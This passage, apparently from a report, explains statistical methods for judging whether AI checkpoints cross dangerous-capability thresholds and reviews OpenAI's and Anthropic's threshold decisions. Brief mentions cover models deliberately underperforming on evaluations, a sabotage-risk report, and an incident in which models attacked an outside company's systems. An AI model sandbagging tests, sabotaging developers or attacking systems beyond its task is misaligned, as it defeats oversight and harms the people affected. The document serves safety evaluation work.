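The measurement error $\varepsilon_t$ has variance $V$ and the step $\eta_t$ has variance $Q$. The Kalman filter is the standard procedure for estimating $\mu_t$ as the scores arrive. It keeps an estimate $s_t$ and that estimate's variance $P_t$, and updates both at each checkpoint:

$$w_t = \frac{P_{t-1}+Q}{P_{t-1}+Q+V}, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1} + w_t\,(y_t - s_{t-1}), \qquad P_t = w_t V$$

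Before the new score arrives, the variance of the old estimate grows by $Q$ because the model may have changed. The filter then weighs this uncertainty against the measurement error, much as partial pooling weighs real differences between tasks against run noise. If tests are precise or the model changes quickly, the new score gets most of the weight. After a few checkpoints the weight settles at a constant value, and the filter becomes ordinary exponential smoothing:

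$$w = \frac{-r+\sqrt{r^2+4r}}{2}, \qquad r = \frac{Q}{V}$$

In the invented series, the measurement variance is 3.2 square points. If the true rate typically moves by 1 point between checkpoints, the step variance is 1 and the weight on each new score is 0.42. If it typically moves by 2 points, the step variance is 4 and the weight is 0.66. The table starts both filters at checkpoint A's score and uses these constant weights throughout. (Letting the weights settle gradually would change the final values by less than 0.1 points.)

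| Checkpoint (invented) | Raw score | Average of last three | Lighter smoothing (weight 0.66) | Heavier smoothing (weight 0.42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| B | 15% | | 14.0% | 13.3% |
| C | 11% | 12.7% | 12.0% | 12.3% |
| D | 16% | 14.0% | 14.6% | 13.9% |
| E | 21% | 16.0% | 18.8% | 16.9% |
| F | 24% | 20.3% | 22.2% | 19.9% |

The raw series passes 20 percent at E. The lighter smoothing passes it at F, and the heavier smoothing doesn't pass it at all.

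All these results therefore depend on the step variance $Q$, which the developer has to estimate or assume. The average squared change between neighbouring scores should be about $Q + 2V$. In the invented series, that average is 16.8 and $V$ is 3.2, so the estimate of $Q$ is 10.4, which would give a weight of 0.80. This suggests that both filters smooth too heavily, although five changes are too few to estimate a variance well. Even with a weight of 0.80, the smoothed value at E would be 19.8 percent.

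The measurement variance of 3.2 includes only run noise, so the filters treat training noise as real movement, which is correct for judging individual checkpoints. A developer interested in the overall trend could add the training variance to $V$. With a training variance of 3.0 and a step variance of 1, the weight would fall from 0.42 to 0.33. Smoothing doesn't reduce task noise, so the success rate on the wider class of tasks could still be several points higher or lower than the smoothed estimate.

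### The cost of delay

Smoothing reduces false alarms by responding only partly to each new score, but this also delays its response to a real rise. If the true success rate rises by $g$ points per checkpoint, the exponentially smoothed value eventually lags behind it by $g(1-w)/w$ points, so the lag is larger when a capability grows faster. At 4 points per checkpoint, the lighter smoothing ends up about 2 points too low and the heavier smoothing more than 5.

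Sudden jumps cause a similar problem. Suppose the true rate had long been 15 percent and then jumped to 25 percent. At the first checkpoint after the jump, the lighter smoothing would typically give 21.6 percent and the heavier 19.2 percent, still under the threshold. If the developer tests every four weeks, the heavier smoothing would delay the alarm by four weeks, during which staff or customers might already be using the model.

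A filter that also estimates a slope lags less during a steady rise, but it estimates that slope from the same noisy scores and can overshoot when growth stops. Re-estimating earlier checkpoints from the whole series also reduces the lag. Once F's score is in, this raises the heavier filter's estimate for E from 16.9 to 18.6 percent. The revised estimate is useful for describing how the capability developed, but it comes too late for an alarm at E.

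A developer can often get a more precise estimate by running the latest checkpoint again. Twelve fresh runs per task would measure E's success rate on the suite with a standard error of 1.0 points, while the heavier filter's estimate has a standard error of 1.2 points even if its assumptions are right. The estimate from fresh runs also doesn't use results from older models, and the developer doesn't have to wait for F.

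### Repeated looks and the best of many scores

A developer that tests every checkpoint has many opportunities for a false alarm. If the model never changes and the developer runs six independent tests, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^6$, or 26 percent. With 20 tests, the chance is 64 percent.

One remedy is to divide the 5 percent among the planned tests. With six tests, each gets about 0.8 percent, and a difference must exceed 2.64 standard errors instead of 1.96 to count as significant. On the 50 invented tasks with 4 runs each, this raises the minimum detectable change between two checkpoints from about 7 points to 9. The developer also has to know in advance how many tests it will run, which is difficult if training may last longer than planned.

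Taking the highest score adds the upward bias described earlier. With six equally capable checkpoints, run noise on the 50 invented tasks makes this bias about 2.3 points, or 1.27 standard errors. (The earlier figure of 3.6 points assumed a true rate of 20 percent and treated all 200 runs as independent.) With 20 checkpoints, it would be 3.3 points. A developer that took the best of six checkpoints for one model and the best of 20 for its successor would see the score rise by about 1 point even if the successor were no more capable.

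*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, reports a case with much larger shrinkage. The developers had selected checkpoints by their scores on 36 questions. With so few questions, the 95 percent interval for a score near 50 percent extends about 16 points in each direction. On 500 samples, the peak scores fell by 7 to 11 points, and the gaps between neighbouring checkpoints were smaller than the noise. Some of the fall could have come from harder questions in the larger set, but selection would produce the same pattern. The original ranking still had some value, because the version that had looked best remained the best of its family.

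If checkpoints really differ, part of the top-scoring checkpoint's lead is real. Suppose training noise and run noise each have a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The best of six checkpoints then scores about 3.2 points above the average. On average half of that lead is real, so dismissing it all as luck would understate the danger and accepting it all would overstate it. Fresh runs of the top-scoring checkpoint avoid the bias if the developer leaves the original runs out of the new estimate.

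### Adding up small deviations

An alarm based on one score at a time can miss a small but lasting rise. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence over several checkpoints. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, traces such methods to Page's 1954 work and recommends them for monitoring language models after release. A good alarm rarely goes off when nothing has changed but goes off soon after a real change. Xie treats the choice of alarm level as a trade-off between these two goals.

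For each checkpoint, the developer calculates how many standard errors the score lies above a baseline, $z_t$, and updates a running sum:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

The allowance $k$ stops small random deviations from piling up. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't make the chart slower to react later. The alarm goes off when $C_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. According to *CUSUM ARL*, a guide from the statistical software maker SigmaXL, $k$ is typically 0.5, which suits shifts of about one standard error. The software's default for $h$ is 5.

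Suppose extensive earlier testing had put the baseline for the invented suite at 12 percent. With a standard error of 1.8 points, the chart looks like this:

| Checkpoint (invented) | Score | Standard errors above 12% | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 15% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| C | 11% | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| D | 16% | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| E | 21% | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| F | 24% | 6.7 | 12.6 |

The chart raises an alarm at E. The simpler rule of raising an alarm whenever a score is more than three standard errors above the baseline would have done the same, because E's score is so high. The chart detects small shifts sooner. By a standard approximation, it would take about 10 checkpoints on average to detect a lasting rise of one standard error, or 1.8 points. The simpler rule would take about 44. If nothing changed, the chart would raise a false alarm about once in 900 checkpoints.

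Few developers test 900 checkpoints of one model, so they can use a lower limit. With $h = 3$, the chart would raise a false alarm about once in 120 checkpoints and detect the 1.8-point rise after about 6. For a dangerous capability, the lower limit is probably better if a false alarm leads only to a round of extra runs.

These averages hold only if scores vary around the baseline through run noise alone. Training noise of the same size would raise the standard deviation to about 2.5 points, and a developer that ignored it would get far more false alarms. A developer that allowed for it, with $h = 5$, would get the alarm in the invented series at F instead of E.

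A CUSUM alarm doesn't show that a change was sudden, either. Training usually improves a model gradually, and even slow progress will eventually set off a chart with a fixed baseline. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used CUSUM to look for a shift in how models' scores on different benchmarks relate to each other, and found a highly significant change in early 2024. It assessed significance by shuffling the order of the models, which it acknowledges can't distinguish a gradual trend from a break. A developer that wants to detect unexpected acceleration should first subtract the expected growth from each score.

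The expected growth depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) looks for the point in training when a model starts to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using checkpoints that are close together at first and further apart later. A large change across a wide gap may simply reflect more training. For the same reason, the step variance in the Kalman filter should grow with the gap.

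### Tests that allow continuous checking

A developer that wants a firm limit on false alarms without fixing the number of tests can use an e-value. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains it as the winnings of someone who bets that something has changed, in a game that would be fair if nothing had. Large winnings are therefore evidence of a change.

Suppose the developer bets against the hypothesis that the average success rate on the 50 tasks has stayed at 12 percent or below. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets on a rate of 20 percent. After a checkpoint with $x$ successes in 200 runs, the money is multiplied by

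$$\left(\frac{0.20}{0.12}\right)^{x}\left(\frac{0.80}{0.88}\right)^{200-x}$$

Every success increases the money by two-thirds, and every failure reduces it by about 9 percent. If the rate has stayed at or below 12 percent, the expected amount never grows. Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) discusses, then limits the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units to at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore raise an alarm at 20 units and keep the overall false alarm rate at or below 5 percent, however many checkpoints it tests. This holds even if some tasks are harder than others, as long as the runs are independent and the developer updates the total only after completing all 200.

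A bettor who stakes everything from A onwards loses nearly all of it on the low early scores. The total has recovered to only 0.01 units by E and doesn't reach the alarm threshold of 20 until F, where it jumps to about 280. If the bettor instead sets aside one-sixth of a unit to start betting at each checkpoint, the total is about 240 at E, so the alarm goes off there. This split has to be planned before testing begins.

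Confidence intervals have a similar extension, called a confidence sequence. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, point out that an ordinary interval loses its guarantee if the evaluator keeps checking it and stops once the result looks good. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95 percent probability, all contain the true value, so the evaluator can stop at any time without losing the guarantee. Each interval is wider than an ordinary one based on the same data.

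Hsu and Shekhar try to reduce the number of questions needed by using earlier models' results to predict which questions a new model will answer correctly, then choosing the most informative questions. Their intervals remain valid even if the predictions are poor. On some datasets, however, choosing questions at random worked better than the more elaborate rules. Stopping early could still save many runs of an expensive agentic suite when a checkpoint's success rate is clearly far from the threshold.

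### Trends across models

Fitting a trend line to many models is also a form of smoothing, with the same trade-off between noise and delay. AISI fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the most capable models on its suite of shorter hacking tasks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Over a year, that is growth by a factor of 5.9, compared with 2.8 under the earlier estimate.

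To check whether one unusual model had pulled the estimate so far below 8 months, AISI left out each model in turn and fitted the curve again. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model explains the drop. But this check can't reveal errors that affect all the models, such as an unrepresentative set of tasks or wrong estimates of how long human experts need. AISI's curve also uses only the most capable models at each time, so a model with a lucky score is more likely to enter the series.

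The estimated growth rate also depends on the trend's starting date. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus Research found a doubling time for offensive cyber capabilities of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. The ratio between those figures is almost the same as the ratio between AISI's two estimates. A long window averages out more noise, but it keeps the estimate close to the old rate after progress has sped up.

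Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later scored well above both of AISI's trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. The two results are not fully independent evidence, because both models nearly saturated the same few long tasks. AISI also notes that a model's estimate can change with later versions even without a new release, so a trend with one value per model depends on which checkpoint the evaluators received.

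Telling a one-off jump from faster growth takes time. Suppose the newest models have four times the time horizon that a 4.7-month doubling time predicted. After a one-off jump, later models would stay at about four times the old trend. If the doubling time had instead fallen to 3 months, they would reach nearly seven times the old trend after six months and about eleven times after a year. Estimates for a single model are so uncertain that an estimate for one new model after six months could easily fit both explanations.

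## From test scores to the probability that a threshold is crossed

Checkpoint E in the invented series scored 21 percent, one point above the danger threshold. What the developer needs to know is the crossing probability, the probability that E's true success rate is above 20 percent. Bayes' rule gives it by combining the test result with the developer's prior. If $\theta$ is the true success rate,

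$$P(\theta \mid \text{score}) \;\propto\; P(\text{score} \mid \theta)\times P(\theta)$$

Suppose scores scatter around the true rate in a normal distribution with standard error $s$, and the prior is flat, so that every rate is equally likely beforehand. After a score of $\hat\theta$, the true rate then has a normal distribution with mean $\hat\theta$ and standard deviation $s$. The crossing probability is the part of that distribution above the threshold $L$:

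$$P(\theta > L) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\theta - L}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than $z$ standard deviations above its mean. If only these 50 tasks matter, the standard error is 1.8 points, E is 0.56 standard errors above the threshold and the crossing probability is 0.71. If the tasks stand for a wider class, the standard error is 4.0 points and the probability is 0.60.

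| Checkpoint (invented) | Score | Crossing probability, these tasks | Crossing probability, wider class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | below 0.001 | 0.02 |
| B | 15% | 0.003 | 0.11 |
| C | 11% | below 0.001 | 0.01 |
| D | 16% | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| E | 21% | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| F | 24% | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The table uses checkpoint B's standard errors throughout. Standard errors are slightly larger at higher success rates, and using those larger values would lower E's probabilities to about 0.69 and 0.59 and F's to about 0.97 and 0.80.

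A flat prior puts 80 percent of the probability above a 20 percent threshold before anyone has run a test, so it is not neutral about whether the threshold is crossed. This hardly matters with 200 runs, but after three failed runs of a single long task, a flat prior still gives a crossing probability of 0.41.

### A prior from earlier checkpoints

By the time it tests E, the developer has already tested A to D and has some idea of how fast the model changes. The Kalman filter used for smoothing turns this into a prior. Its estimate before each new score is the prior, and its estimate afterwards, with its standard error, gives a crossing probability. The result depends on how far the developer thinks the true rate typically moves between checkpoints:

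| Typical change between checkpoints (invented) | Crossing probability at E, these tasks | Crossing probability at F, these tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.004 | 0.47 |
| 2 points | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| 3.2 points | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| No limit (flat prior) | 0.71 | 0.99 |

Depending on the prior, the same scores give E a crossing probability anywhere from almost zero to 0.71. The typical change estimated from the scores is about 3.2 points, but this estimate is rough. These priors also assume no growth on average, so a developer that expects growth should get a higher probability. A prior that favours small changes delays detection of a large one, just as heavy smoothing delays an alarm.

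Published evidence about real models is often convincing only with a prior of this sort. In November 2025, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.5 against the same AI research threshold it later used for Opus 4.6, and on similar evidence. Benchmark scores were by then barely enough to rule out a crossing, but none of 18 heavy users thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

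Someone who knew only this should have been fairly unsure. It was reasonable to agree with Anthropic, but largely because earlier models had been well short of the threshold and Opus 4.5 did not seem to be a big scale-up from them. METR's independent time horizon results also supported Anthropic's conclusion.

That reasoning depends on the assumption of continuity, which is least reliable when a developer has just changed its training methods. Opus 4.5 may have had much more reinforcement learning than Opus 4.1, and if so, the prior should have allowed for a larger jump. Anthropic's staff knew how the model had been trained and outsiders didn't, so the two groups could reasonably estimate different probabilities that the threshold was crossed from the same test results.

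### From a score to a capability in the world

A threshold usually concerns what someone could do with a model, so evaluators have to judge which score corresponds to it. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 percent on a test built from real engineering problems its staff had solved. It thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score 85 percent. Even with only 50 independent problems, the gap between the two scores would be about four standard errors, so chance is a minor concern. The conclusion that the model is below the threshold depends mainly on whether 85 percent is the right cutoff.

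Doubt about the line can go into the formula. If the score at which the real danger begins has a standard deviation of $\sigma_L$ around the chosen line, the crossing probability becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\theta - L}{\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma_L^2}}\right)$$

With a $\sigma_L$ of 5 points, checkpoint F's probability for the wider class falls from 0.84 to 0.73, while B's rises from 0.11 to 0.22. Even if unlimited testing on new tasks confirmed F's 24 percent exactly, F's probability would only reach 0.79. To be more certain, the developer would have to learn more about the threat. Anthropic had this problem with Opus 4.5 and state weapons programmes, where it said it had a limited understanding of who the threat actors were, which capabilities they needed and how those capabilities would translate into risk.

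A suite also tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do, because success without cheating shows that the model has an ability, while failure may be due to a poor harness or deliberate underperformance. Even a sound lower bound can overstate what the model can do against real targets if they are harder than the test, for instance because someone is defending them.

### How a crossing can go undetected

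Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, work out how far such a lower bound may be below the true level. They place every test on a single scale of danger, $y$. The AI system has a true level $y_t$ and always fails tests above it. Tests at or below that level reveal the capability at a rate $r(y)$, which they call the test sensitivity. The evaluators' estimate, $\hat y$, is the highest level that any test has detected.

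To find the distribution of this estimate, divide the scale between some level $y$ and the true level into tiny steps of width $du$. The tests in each step detect the capability with probability $r(u)\,du$. The estimate ends up at or below $y$ only if none of the steps above $y$ produces a detection. Multiplying all those chances of failure gives

$$P(\hat y \le y) = \exp\!\left(-\int_y^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

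With a constant rate $k$, the average estimate is $(1-e^{-k y_t})/k$ below the true level. This shortfall soon approaches $1/k$ as $y_t$ grows. (Bova and colleagues define the bias as the average estimate minus the true level, which makes it negative, but they describe it as positive.) If the system has passed a threshold $y^*$, the probability that the tests have missed this is $e^{-k(y_t-y^*)}$.

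Suppose a system is at level 6 and the threshold is at 5. With a rate of 2 per level, the tests detect the crossing 86 percent of the time and the average estimate is 5.5. With a rate of 0.5, they detect it only 39 percent of the time and the average falls to 4.1, so evaluators would typically believe the system was safely below a threshold it had already passed.

A clean result is more reassuring when the tests are sensitive. Suppose the developer thinks levels 4 and 6 are equally likely, and no test detects anything at level 5 or above. The probability that the threshold is crossed falls from 0.50 to 0.12 with the sensitive tests, but only to 0.38 with the weak ones.

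Bova and colleagues run a longer example in which danger rises from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. They compare two detection rates, and rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. They then suppose that evaluators ran out of resources for harder tests, so the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6.

| Tests | Crossings never detected | Average delay when detected |
|---|---|---|
| Rate 2 throughout | almost none | 0.5 levels |
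| Rate 0.5 throughout | 8% | 1.5 levels |
| Rate 2, falling to 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | just under 0.5 levels |
| Rate 0.5, falling to 0.1 above level 6 | 41% | 1.3 levels |

The last row has a shorter average delay than the second even though its tests are worse. The average covers only detected crossings, and the worse tests never detect many of the crossings that better tests would have detected late. An evaluator who reported only the delay would make the worse tests look better.

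If evaluators concentrate on the most severe tests instead, they lose track of the system as it approaches the threshold and may be surprised when it crosses. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting effort between tests near the current estimate and tests well above it.

Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their model allows no false positives, but an estimate that takes the highest detection is especially sensitive to them. If the suite has 20 tests above the system's true level and each has a 2 percent chance of a false positive, at least one will occur about a third of the time. The model also uses a single scale of danger, which is hard to defend when one checkpoint is better at biology and another at hacking.

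In the examples with fixed rates, a failure at one level doesn't make a failure at the next more likely. In reality, a poor harness or a model that refuses can cause failures across the whole suite. If there is a 10 percent chance of this, even the most sensitive tests will miss at least a tenth of crossings, though they would miss almost none if failures were independent.

The detection rates are hard to measure, as Bova and colleagues say, particularly at levels no system has reached. The model is therefore more useful for deciding where to add tests than for calculating the probability that a real system has crossed a threshold.

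### How high a probability should trigger action

A developer that acts on a false alarm pays a cost $C_F$, such as a delayed release or safeguards that obstruct legitimate users. If it fails to act on a real danger, the cost is $C_M$, the harm that acting would have prevented. With a crossing probability of $p$, the expected cost of acting needlessly is $(1-p)C_F$ and the expected cost of a miss is $pC_M$. Acting is better when the second is larger, which means when

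$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the developer should treat the threshold as crossed at any probability above 0.5. If a miss is 9 times as harmful, the cutoff is 0.1, and at 99 times it is 0.01. If the crossing probability for Claude Mythos 5.2 was 0.32, a rough estimate from Anthropic's refits, treating the threshold as crossed would be the better choice if a miss were more than about 2.1 times as harmful as a false alarm.

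The cutoff also depends on the action. Even a probability of 1 or 2 percent can justify extra test runs, because they take few resources. Cancelling a release is a far greater loss to the developer, so it needs a higher probability. Most safety decisions are a sequence of such steps, and a developer can take the less burdensome ones while it collects evidence on whether the more drastic ones are needed.

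A cutoff on probability is equivalent to a safety margin on the score, and the margin must be wider when the test is noisier. In the invented series, a cutoff of 0.1 means acting at any score above 14.9 percent if the tasks represent a wider class, or above 17.7 percent if only these tasks matter.

With the wider class, the developer would apply safeguards at B, remove them at C and restore them at D. Keeping them at C would be better, since the fall from B to C could easily be luck and removing safeguards for one checkpoint saves little.

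The hard part is estimating the losses from each kind of error. People may disagree by a factor of ten or more about the harm from a miss, which changes the cutoff by almost the same factor. A developer bears much of the loss from a false alarm, while the harm from a miss falls mostly on the public, so a developer that counts only its own losses will set the cutoff too high.

### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

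OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026 resembles this sequence of steps, although OpenAI did not give a probability in either of its main announcements. Under its framework for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

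In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra. It based this view on a few days of preliminary tests and on expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, isolated its test environments and began monitoring the model's actions during training and evaluation. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

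"Cannot rule out" is a much weaker claim than "probably has". It means only that the probability of a crossing is too high to ignore. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated for the first time that the company believed the model met the threshold.

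According to that announcement, Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but this wasn't enough because OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, a component of web browsers. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

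Unknown flaws can't have leaked into the training data, so these results are much stronger evidence of a real capability than the perfect score. But OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" critical systems without human intervention. The announcement describes one browser and one operating system, and it doesn't make clear how much the experts contributed. An outsider can reasonably conclude that Astra was close to or above the threshold, but has to rely on OpenAI to know which.

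Acting early contributed to delays in parts of Astra's development and release. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems, so a false alarm can reduce security too. Part of the delay came from the Hugging Face incident, in which other models had attacked an outside company's systems. OpenAI had paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks because of that incident.

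### Anthropic's move towards overall risk

Anthropic now relies less on deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model under its existing safeguards if the model was sufficiently far from the next threshold, but needed stronger safeguards if the model had passed it. An earlier version had specified tests in advance and a sixfold buffer between a model and the threshold. Anthropic dropped both in October 2024 because preset tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and because the science of evaluation was too immature to say how large a buffer should be.

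Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still lists capability thresholds and requires Anthropic to discuss whether its models have crossed them. But the main document is now a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. It estimates the danger that remains after safeguards, gives an overall level of risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic explained that it made the change because preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it anticipated. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but nobody could tell whether they had passed it.

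In that situation, Anthropic has usually acted as though the model had crossed the threshold. It finds it hard to say with full confidence whether any of its models can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it treats its recent models as able to and applies the corresponding safeguards. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the AI research threshold but met the threshold's requirements anyway. One of these was a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users or developers, which Anthropic had committed to writing for every leading model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. When the required safeguards impose a small enough burden, even a fairly low probability of crossing justifies them, and the probability doesn't need to be estimated precisely.

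An overall assessment can also include evidence that capability scores don't reflect. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from models acting in unintended ways from "very low" to "low" because a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. But an outsider can't easily tell how much evidence it takes to move from one rating to the next.

### Fixed lines and judgment

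A fixed line makes it harder for a developer to explain away an unwelcome result. Bova and colleagues list such dismissals among the barriers to effective testing, because people under a tight deadline may dismiss early warnings as false positives and work to justify doing so. Outsiders can also check whether a developer kept to a fixed line and plan around it. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that the February rewrite broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle.

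Threshold definitions can also change. Anthropic revised its definition of the AI research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it specified that AI progress has to speed up overall. A model that only offset a slowdown from other causes would not count, however large its contribution. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since the threshold is meant to capture the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, which the company admits has been hard to define. But probabilities of crossing the threshold can't be compared if they were calculated under different definitions.

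The argument for judgment is that a test's cutoff score can be too low or too high, and a developer that applies it mechanically will repeat the error with every model. Opus 4.5 had roughly reached its benchmark cutoffs, but in Anthropic's view it fell well short of the ability they were meant to indicate. A developer using judgment can also consider safeguards, which a capability score does not measure.

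Anthropic also argues that the world may become less safe if one developer pauses while others with weaker protections carry on. In the decision rule, a miss then counts for less, because holding back one model prevents less harm when similar models are available elsewhere. The argument may be right, but every developer can make it, and they could all end up ignoring a danger that each recognises. Anthropic's policy requires approval from its board and a separate oversight trust when the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

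The research centre GovAI takes a middle position. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

A developer can use judgment to estimate the probability that a threshold has been crossed and still set the cutoff for each action in advance. The estimate requires judgment because it involves priors, uncertainty about where the threshold lies, and different kinds of evidence. The cutoffs are easier to set because they depend on how bad each kind of error would be, which the developer can estimate before it sees any results. If the developer published both the estimate and the cutoffs, a reviewer who put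 the probability at 0.3 instead of the developer's 0.05 could show which decision would change.

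## How a forecast of a yes-or-no outcome should move

Suppose a developer's forecasters estimate each month the probability that one of its models will cross a particular danger threshold by 31 December. Their estimates will rise and fall, as test scores do, but if a forecast is rational, its next change should be zero on average, and its total movement should on average match the uncertainty it started with. A developer can use both facts to check whether its forecasts are noisy or too slow to respond.

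### Why the next change should average zero

Suppose today's forecast is 30 percent and new test results are due next month. The forecasters see a 40 percent chance of a high score, which would raise their forecast to 60 percent, and a 60 percent chance of a low score, which would lower it to 10 percent. The average of these two future forecasts, weighted by how likely each is, is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 30 percent, the same as today's forecast.

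The two always match if the forecasters are consistent. Let $p_t$ be today's forecast and $p_{t+1}(e)$ the forecast after seeing evidence $e$. By the law of total probability,

$$p_t = \sum_e P(e)\,P(\text{crossing}\mid e) = \sum_e P(e)\,p_{t+1}(e) = E[p_{t+1}]$$

Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. If the forecasters expect next month's forecast to average 40 percent, they should say 40 percent today.

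The rule applies to the forecast, not to the quantities it is based on. In *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) point out that poll averages sometimes move predictably. In July 1988, a well-informed political scientist could have expected opinion to shift towards George H. W. Bush, so a reasonable forecast of the election would already have included that shift. Likewise, a developer that expects a model's success rate to rise by 2 points a month should already include that growth in its forecast. Forecasters who treat the latest success rate as final will start too low and have to raise their forecast repeatedly.

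### Why no news is news

An average change of zero doesn't mean that rises and falls are equally likely. Suppose the forecasters see a 40 percent chance of a crossing in the next twelve months, with a constant hazard, which means that the chance is the same in each month if no crossing has happened yet. The chance of getting through all twelve months without a crossing is 0.6. With $m$ months left, the forecast should be

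$$p = 1 - 0.6^{\,m/12}$$

| Months without a crossing (invented) | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 6 | 23% |
| 9 | 12% |
| 11 | 4% |

In the first month, there is a 4 percent chance that the crossing happens and the forecast rises by 60 points, and a 96 percent chance that it doesn't happen and the forecast falls by about 2.6 points. The expected change is zero, even though a fall is far more likely.

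Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, uses this kind of asymmetry to explain why forecasts on good platforms often move steadily in one direction. The asymmetry can also arise without a deadline. For example, a forecast of 80 percent might have a five in six chance of rising to 84 percent and a one in six chance of falling to 60 percent. Lewis concludes that a predictable direction is an unreliable sign of irrationality.

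Deadlines are very common in forecasting questions. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed a four-year forecasting tournament on world politics. Of the questions that could be classified, 73 percent depended on timing and ended with no change from the status quo. Lowering forecasts as time passed would generally have helped on those questions, but doing so mechanically would have hurt on questions where the event happened.

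How fast the forecast should fall depends on when a crossing is likely. If the only realistic candidate is a model due in November, the lack of a crossing by June is not evidence either way, and the forecast should stay at 40 percent. If the forecasters are unsure of the hazard, the forecast should fall faster than in the table. For example, if they think the twelve-month chance is equally likely to be 10 or 70 percent, six months without a crossing makes 10 percent more plausible, and the forecast should be about 20 percent instead of 23.

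Not detecting a crossing is also weaker evidence against one when tests can miss it. If the tests would have detected half of the crossings in the first six months, the forecast should fall only to about 32 percent.

### How much a forecast should move in total

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derive a test from the martingale property. They measure a forecast's movement as the sum of its squared changes, and its uncertainty as $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100 percent. For a rational forecast, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

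The proof takes one line of algebra. If the forecast goes from $p$ to $p'$, then

$$(p'-p)^2 - \big[p(1-p) - p'(1-p')\big] = (2p-1)(p-p')$$

The forecasters already know $p$, and $p-p'$ averages zero, so the right-hand side also averages zero. Adding up the steps gives the same result for any period. No uncertainty remains once the outcome is known, so the total movement of a forecast that starts at $p_0$ should average $p_0(1-p_0)$.

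If a forecast starts at 30 percent, the squares of its changes should add up to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average by the time the question resolves. If forecasters learned nothing until the last day, the forecast would rise by 70 points with probability 0.3 or fall by 30 points with probability 0.7, so the average squared change would be 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Earlier evidence spreads the movement over more steps but leaves the average total unchanged.

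Suppose the forecast swings six times between 30 and 50 percent. Each swing adds 0.2², or 0.04, so the six add up to 0.24, already more than the expected total. The forecast is then back at 30 percent, and its remaining movement will add another 0.21 on average.

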